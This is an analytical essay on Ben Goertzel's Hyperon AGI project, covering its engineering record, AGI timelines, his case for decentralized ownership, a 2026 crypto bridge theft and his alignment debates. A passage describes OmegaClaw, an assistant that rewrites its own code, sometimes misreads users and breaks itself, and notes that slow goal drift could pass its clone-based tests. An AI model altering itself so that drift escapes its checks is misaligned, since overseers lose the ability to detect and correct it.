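Most computers keep data in memory chips and do calculations in a separate processor. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers, so processors keep data they are likely to need soon in small, fast caches. This design works well for LLMs, which mostly multiply large blocks of numbers stored in order. A graphics processor can fetch a whole block and perform thousands of multiplications at once.

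Matching a pattern in a graph is much less orderly. The program must follow a link from one atom to another, which may be anywhere in memory, before it can find out which address it needs next, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. André de Senna, who leads development of Hyperon's distributed Atomspace, found that standard database caching methods had the same weakness, because the atoms a program needs together are often not those it stored or used together.

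Simuli and TrueAGI, a company formed to sell Hyperon-based systems to businesses, planned a chip that would hold an Atomspace and match patterns where the data is stored. Goertzel and colleagues say the chip was in early development in October 2023 and might support only some kinds of query. Simuli was also prototyping a chip for hypervectors, very long strings of numbers that make it quick to find memories similar to a given cue.

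### Hyperon's record to 2026

When the 2023 paper came out, the team had an early MeTTa interpreter and a prototype of the distributed Atomspace. The prototype held 300 million atoms on five servers. De Senna called the response times encouraging but gave no figures. Potapov thought the Atomspace would eventually have to hold at least as much information as LLMs absorb, and the LLMs of 2023 trained on a trillion or more tokens. Atoms and tokens are not equivalent, but the prototype was clearly far from that target.

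The roadmap scheduled an alpha version for about the end of March 2024. IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories* lists a 19 November 2025 report on the launch of the Hyperon framework. The ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET formed with Fetch.ai and CUDOS, had unveiled "Alpha 1" at the Web Summit in Lisbon. Goertzel said the Atomspace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable". The announcement included no measurements and left improvements for denser workloads to future modules.

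A few months later, Hammer reported a speed figure for PeTTa, a program that translates MeTTa into Prolog, an established logic programming language whose implementations have been tuned for decades. Hammer, who designed PeTTa, writes in *MeTTa language transpiler* that it runs MeTTa code at least about 500 times faster, on average, than the project's earlier interpreter. Hammer also explains that the earlier interpreter lacked most of the usual optimizations, so the ratio partly reflects how slow Hyperon had been.

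TrueAGI calls PeTTa production-ready in its March 2026 release notes, *PeTTa v1.0*, which list connections to LLMs and neural network libraries. PLN had moved to PeTTa in February. In *PLN v0.6*, TrueAGI describes that release as work on integration and reliability, with no new kinds of reasoning.

Another component, MORK, is a faster engine for the Atomspace. TrueAGI's *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel* estimates that the engine could accelerate important uses "by thousands to millions of times". In February 2026 the code was public but had no formal release yet.

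Hyperon's applications are modest. In 2023 Rejuve Biotech, a company linked to SingularityNET, was using it to help analyze the genes of fruit flies that live several times longer than normal. A Minecraft assistant and a rewritable memory for the LLMs behind the robots Sophia, Grace and Desdemona were still ideas for demonstrations. Grace, a robot for elder care, then ran partly on the old OpenCog, and its developers were working on moving it to Hyperon. By early 2026 Hammer and a colleague were using PeTTa at their company, Life-like AI, for reasoning in mobile robots. Their reasoner comes from NARS, a separate AGI project, which at least shows that MeTTa is useful to people with other theories of intelligence.

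All the numbers so far measure the software's speed and capacity, not how well Hyperon solves problems. No published Hyperon results comparable with those of frontier LLMs have been found, either on the ARC-AGI tests or in advanced mathematics. The store, the language and the logic engine work, but it is as unclear as it was in 2023 whether they produce cognitive synergy on a useful scale.

### Scaled learning and hand-designed minds

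In chess, speech recognition and translation, researchers spent years building human expertise into their programs, but simpler methods with more computing power or data eventually beat them. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this "the bitter lesson" in 2019. Hyperon's history is consistent with this pattern, and a skeptic would expect simpler methods to beat it too, because its designers have decided in advance what kinds of memory and reasoning a mind needs.

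Hyperon's developers would write the initial procedures, and the system would then learn more of its own. Goertzel already found the idea of typing in all the knowledge by hand absurd by the early 1980s, when rule-based systems seemed to him to dominate academic AI. Neural networks were disappointing for decades until they received enough data and computing power, and he thinks the same may be true of logic and evolutionary learning. He remarked that nobody had ever given resources on the scale of GPT-4's to a related method, which searches for the shortest description of its data. In the Hyperon paper, he joked that the project would be far better funded if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin. MORK's developers argue that deep learning advanced partly because good software let researchers use the full power of their hardware, and that symbolic AI has had no software as good.

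This is a reasonable explanation for slow progress, but progress would also be slow if the design were wrong. Neural networks produced striking results before they had enormous budgets. In 2012 AlexNet, trained on two consumer graphics cards, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hyperon has not yet produced a comparable result on a small budget.

Another program, AlexNot, has come somewhat closer. Case and Danger introduced it in 2026 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It contains no neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. AlexNot uses evolutionary search, guided by built-in pattern detectors, to find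 short programs that reproduce the examples.

AlexNot scored only 13.33% on the public puzzles, but it used just 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger put it on a par with the three best contest entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those entries faced a different, private set of puzzles. AlexNot finished quickly enough to leave time on the contest's hardware to run NVARC, the winning neural system from 2025. Together they scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest. The two percentages come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much either system contributed. Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either system alone, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

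AlexNot is a different system from Hyperon, and its success supports only part of Goertzel's case. It shows that symbolic search can still add something to a neural network, very cheaply. But an ensemble combines the answers of systems that work separately, whereas cognitive synergy requires them to help each other while solving a problem. The result also doesn't show that a hybrid needs a symbolic hub to compete with the best LLMs. GPT-6 Astra already does well on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to these puzzles, while Case and Danger have so far only sketched how AlexNot might attempt it.

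## Timelines, risk and decentralization from 2023 to 2026

Long before the episode, Goertzel was predicting that AGI would come soon. Around 2007 he gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, brought this up in a 2026 conversation, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel replied that humanity hadn't really tried until ChatGPT shocked the people who control the money.

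Goertzel's predicted dates for AGI have been fairly stable since 2023. In July 2023, on SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023), he put AGI three to seven years away, or 2026 to 2030. In November he told The Jim Rutt Show that the odds of AGI within five years, by late 2028, were perhaps 60 to 40, up from even. In early 2024, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he told Koetsier that a machine as intelligent as "a really smart human on their best day" was three to eight years away, or 2027 to 2032. He told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, though AGI might arrive in 2027 or slip to 2032.

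The first of those windows opened in July 2026, and Goertzel doesn't think any system has reached AGI yet. The absence of AGI so far is only weak evidence against him. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over five years works out to about 17% a year and 42% by November 2026. Someone who started with that estimate and has seen no AGI should now put the chance at about 31% for the remaining two years. Goertzel would probably put more of the chance in the later years, because he expects progress to speed up.

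Goertzel took the 2029 date from Ray Kurzweil, who published it in 2005, but he expects faster progress after that. Kurzweil put the singularity, when machines far exceed the whole human species, in 2045. Goertzel expects AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching the human level, and far more so in another year or two. He thinks an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its software, before anyone builds new chips. It might improve more slowly if it were cautious about altering its own mind, as he would be about altering his.

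### Doubting LLMs and expecting AGI soon

Goertzel doubts LLMs but still gives early dates for AGI because his forecast doesn't depend on them. Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power and estimated when an ordinary machine would match a human brain. Any kind of software might then use that power. Goertzel thinks the ideas needed for AGI already exist. Researchers have worked on logical reasoning systems since the 1960s and evolutionary learning since the 1970s.

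Goertzel thinks LLMs also help. He told Koetsier that transformers might end up as 20% of an AGI's design, supplying it with facts and helping it decide what to pay attention to. He said ChatGPT's success had also made it much easier to raise money for other kinds of AI.

But most of the new money goes to LLMs, the approach he doubts. In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel complained that the leading companies weren't trying to solve creativity, because they could automate much of the economy without it. If he is right about LLMs, AGI by 2029 requires those companies to change direction or a smaller team such as his to make a breakthrough. He said in the same debate that Hyperon's infrastructure had taken three years to build and now basically worked. His team was only then starting to move decades of AGI prototypes onto it.

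### The argument for many owners

By "decentralized" Goertzel means that a system has no central owner or controller. It isn't enough to spread the computation over many machines, since Google does that within its own server farms. His case for releasing AGI this way, put together from several interviews, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever controls the first AGI will shape its aims. A government would want an advantage over other countries, and a company would want profit.
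2. Narrow control invites misuse and racing. If the American and Chinese leaders each had an AGI, each would be tempted to let it upgrade itself faster than the other's.
3. A wise and democratic world government won't be there in time to take charge.
4. Large systems can work without a single owner, as the internet and Linux do.

He concludes that many independent parties should run AGI.

Goertzel cited OpenAI as an example of how aims drift. He told SuperDataScience that its people were good and wanted to help the world, but that it had gone from an open-source nonprofit to a closed company allied with a giant corporation. He blamed the ease of building things for a narrower purpose, and thought this was a bigger danger than villains who set out to make killer robots.

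The argument gives good reasons to fear a few owners controlling AGI, but it doesn't show that many owners would be safer, because they could race each other too. With Shapira, Goertzel presented a choice between two frightening outcomes, in which either groups in every country have their own human-level AGI or Trump, Xi and Putin have one each. Other possibilities include a treaty among the few countries able to build AGI, or a laboratory that several governments own jointly. Goertzel thinks geopolitics is moving away from such arrangements. He may be right, but his conclusion depends heavily on that political forecast.

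### How far the Linux comparison goes

Some big companies own much more of the internet than an ordinary person does, but none can shut it down alone. Goertzel told Koetsier that if aliens kidnapped the entire core team of Linux developers, other programmers could form a new one. AI research has some of the same resilience because scientists in many countries publish their algorithms and share their code.

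Anyone can install Linux on a cheap computer, but Goertzel estimated in early 2024 that training a good open model took at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The training data was also too large for most people to store, and companies often couldn't legally share it. He thought these barriers were partly why big firms were so willing to give away their code.

Goertzel's answer was to pool computers. Cryptocurrency miners already had buildings, electricity and cooling, so they could upgrade some of their machines and run AI on them. Phones and laptops could handle smaller jobs, such as adjusting a trained model to its user.

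Slow connections between the machines limit this plan. A full copy of a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. A data-center link at 400 gigabits per second can send that in about three seconds, but a home connection at 100 megabits per second needs about three hours, and training requires very many exchanges. Engineers can make the exchanges smaller and less frequent, but a scattered network is still at a large disadvantage.

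Linux is also a poor guide to what happens when a release turns out to be dangerous. When programmers find a security hole in Linux, they publish a fix, and users install it to protect themselves. But if a released AGI can design weapons well, the person most likely to misuse it has no reason to install a fix, and nobody can recall that person's copy.

Even the internet is less decentralized than the comparison suggests. In a conversation with UX Magazine, Goertzel described it as caught between openness and domination. He called GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is developed, "beautifully open and democratic and owned by a big tech company". He added that big tech companies still built the big AI models.

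### SingularityNET in practice

SingularityNET was Goertzel's attempt to build the infrastructure early. It started in 2017 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record that many computers maintain together. Developers would run AI programs on their own machines and connect them to the network. The programs could use one another's services and pay in tokens, so that a translation program might pay a speech program to read its output aloud. Goertzel hoped the network as a whole would become more intelligent than its parts.

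In July 2023 Goertzel told SuperDataScience that the platform worked but hadn't attracted as many users as he'd hoped. Ethereum was slow and its fees were high, so most AI developers had little reason to use the platform. From about 2020 SingularityNET created its own customers, including projects for longevity research and crypto trading. It also started NuNet, which pools people's spare computing power.

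Goertzel sensibly concluded that although people liked the image generator Stable Diffusion being open source, they would probably choose a closed product that worked twice as well. To make decentralized AGI succeed, he would have to launch something much smarter than ChatGPT and let people discover that it also had no owner. The plan is hard to carry out because his side has to build the most capable system before decentralization can do any good.

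In 2024 SingularityNET merged its token with other projects' tokens as part of the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. When Shapira spoke to Goertzel, the combined token had a market value of $541 million. "Hype goes faster than technology," Goertzel joked. The alliance was also developing its own blockchain, the ASI Chain, on which programmers would write contracts in MeTTa, Hyperon's language. An early version for developers was running when Goertzel talked to UX Magazine, and in 2026 he expected the full launch around the end of the year. Nine years after SingularityNET began, it had a valuable token and a lot of infrastructure, but not the much smarter system that was supposed to attract users.

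In September 2026 a thief exposed a weakness in that infrastructure by attacking several bridges, programs that let people move tokens between blockchains. A bridge typically locks up a token on one chain and issues a matching one on another once it receives a valid signature. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reports that the attacker drained 8.7 million tokens from Fetch.ai's bridge and created hundreds of millions of counterfeit ones, including 900 million of SingularityNET's AGIX. The attacker made only about $2.25 million because the price of the counterfeits collapsed. White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, adds that almost $290,000 came from a payroll contract.

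According to Rekt, a site that covers crypto thefts, the attacker had got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure, and the signatures that authorized the counterfeits were valid. The blockchains worked as designed, but control over the bridge was concentrated enough for one intruder to take it. On 21 September, most of the signing keys reportedly still hadn't been changed. The theft involved tokens, not AI, but an AGI network with no official owner could still depend on a few keys in one organization's account.

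Goertzel has a financial interest in the argument for decentralization, because his tokens are likely to be worth more if more people believe that AGI needs a decentralized network. SingularityNET reserved a stockpile of tokens at its launch and uses them to pay developers. He described to Shapira a future service costing perhaps $500 a month, whose software would convert customers' dollars into ASI tokens behind the scenes, creating "massive token utility". The service would come from OpenBGI, a new venture with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm, which he presented as what OpenAI should have been.

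### Why Goertzel expects AGI to be beneficial

Goertzel thinks many people make a mistake when they imagine a powerful AI by asking what they would do in its place. He told Koetsier that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that engineers don't have to reproduce the evolution that made people like that. They can put compassion among an AGI's main goals, design it to understand itself and others, and let it mature by working with people on useful projects.

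Alignment, which means making an AI's aims and behavior match what people want, took up almost 14 minutes of the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025). Goertzel argued about it at greater length with Shapira. He compared it to raising children. Shapira objected that children are born with much of their compassion. Goertzel accepted that the capacity is innate and said that an AGI's designers would have to provide an equivalent.

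He has also tried to prove that good values would last while an AGI rewrites itself. His argument uses fixed points, which are states that a process leaves unchanged. For example, repeatedly halving any number and adding 1 brings it closer and closer to 2, while 2 itself stays the same. Goertzel would like to show that compassion is like the 2 in this example, so that even a nasty AGI would move toward it, but he told Shapira that he hadn't managed to convince himself. He believes he has shown only that an AGI that is already compassionate, has the right design and has plenty of computing resources will probably stay compassionate.

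The need for resources is a serious limitation. A superintelligence might simulate the effects of a change to its own mind before making it, but a machine at about the human level couldn't do this reliably. Goertzel admits that he has no mathematical proof for that stage, although he thinks the time between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence is the most dangerous, because people will be trying to use these systems against each other.

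His team has already seen small failures. OmegaClaw, an experimental assistant, combines an LLM with a symbolic memory and can rewrite parts of its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstood its user and did the wrong thing. At other times it changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The developers now have it test changes on a clone of itself first. This is a good way to catch changes that break the program, but a slow drift in OmegaClaw's goals would be much harder to notice, since the clone would still run and might behave well throughout the test.

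Shapira pressed him on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading". He conceded that a highly intelligent system with terrible goals was probably possible in principle, but he cared about which systems people were likely to build. Shapira agreed that this was the important question, but they disagreed about how hard it is to build a good one. Goertzel thought it was about as hard as other major engineering achievements and that the main obstacle was funding. Shapira replied that nobody knew how to make an AGI's successors keep its values, and Goertzel had no proof to offer about the early stages.

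Shapira also argued that people and AIs all share one "game board", so one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this childish. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter at every playground game, but that wasn't the point of his life. The reply shows that a powerful being may have better things to do than defeat weaker ones. But such a being could still harm them as a side effect, the way people kill insects when they build a city over a meadow.

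### Whether many owners make AGI safer

Shapira said that he would love a decentralized future but couldn't see how the balance of power would work if everyone had superhuman AI. Goertzel's long-term answer is a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, in which AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly. He thinks they would cooperate because agents that share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide them. He conceded that a mindplex could also be malevolent. He offered no comparable mechanism for the years before superintelligence and said only that a few strongmen would be worse.

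If three owners each have a 5% chance per year of letting their AGI do something disastrous, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 14%. With a thousand owners who are fifty times as careful, at 0.1% each, the chance is about 63%. More owners can still be the better choice if each disaster is smaller and the other 999 can contain it. But if one system can do irreversible damage, adding owners mostly raises the chance of it.

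Cybercrime poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If a criminal downloads an open model, its developers can't cut off access. A company that controls its model can close a customer's account, but criminals can still use stolen accounts. If ordinary good security can stop most attacks made with widely available AI, that lends some support to Goertzel's proposal, but the proposal concerns much more capable systems.

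Goertzel calls himself a supporter of "d/acc", or decentralized acceleration, and doesn't want to speed up every kind of AI. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he said nobody could estimate it rationally and offered π percent. He thought the danger would be considerable even without AGI, given nuclear weapons and the new weapons people would invent. Shapira then asked whether he would turn a dial that halved the time to everyone's next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and the dial would keep him ahead.

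The dial would keep him ahead, but by less. If his team needed three years and a rival needed four, it would cut these to eighteen months and two years, shrinking his lead from a year to six months. If he is wrong about being ahead, he would be speeding up the people he least wants to win.

### From the pause letter to the slowdown proposal

In March 2023, a few weeks before the episode, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Goertzel writes in his September paper that its "two authors" took opposite sides, one signing the letter and the other speaking out against it. The published paper lists only Goertzel as author, and he doesn't say which side he took. He thanks Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, for the conversations that led to the paper. If Marcus was the second author, then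 Goertzel was the one who spoke out against the letter.

Opposition would fit the rest of the paper. Goertzel thought it dubious to bring up the existential risks of AGI in connection with LLMs, which he considered very far from AGI. If LLMs later became part of an AGI, it would be a different sort of system with its own ethical problems. For LLMs, he wanted society to deal with misinformation and lost jobs. In early 2024 he told Koetsier that AI might make 80% to 95% of jobs obsolete before AGI arrived, and he was especially worried about developing countries. He thought governments had badly handled the pandemic, which was a much smaller problem.

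By 2026 he no longer distinguished so firmly between AGI and less general AI. "I also think subhuman AI could kill everybody," he told Shapira. His example was a coding assistant with access to American military systems, where a bug might be enough to cause such a catastrophe. That weakens the case for separate policies, since regulators can't safely wait for AGI if less general systems can do catastrophic damage.

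On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the leading AI companies to deliberately slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly added their names, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The White House objected, and Beijing called it fearmongering. If companies don't yet know how to control their models, slower progress gives them more time to learn.

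Goertzel answered two days later. He granted that much of what the supporters said was reasonable, that the industry was not being careful enough, that the risks were real, and that the warnings now came from practical people who worked on real AI systems. But he called the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive" in his title, and argued that sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He traced this to a conflict between selfish and group-minded motives that evolution left in everyone, himself included, and that people hide from themselves. In his view, people, companies and countries mostly become evil under pressure, so it makes little sense to look for the right ones to entrust with AGI.

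This is a fair warning about companies that propose rules for their own industry. It doesn't settle whether slowing down would reduce the danger, because people with selfish motives can still be right. The same suspicion applies to Goertzel, whose project would benefit if everyone kept going and the public distrusted the biggest companies. If any group can go wrong under pressure, so can each of the many owners he wants. Decentralization would limit what each owner controlled, but competition among them might create the pressure he describes.

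He has become more pessimistic about who is likely to control AGI. In early 2024 he told Koetsier that AI was developing like Linux and the internet, and he didn't expect even an oligopoly of three companies. Two years later, in conversation with Shapira, he was weighing a world of many AGIs against one in which three heads of state had them. He thinks the danger is much closer than it was in 2023, but he still wants to deal with it by building a different kind of AGI first.
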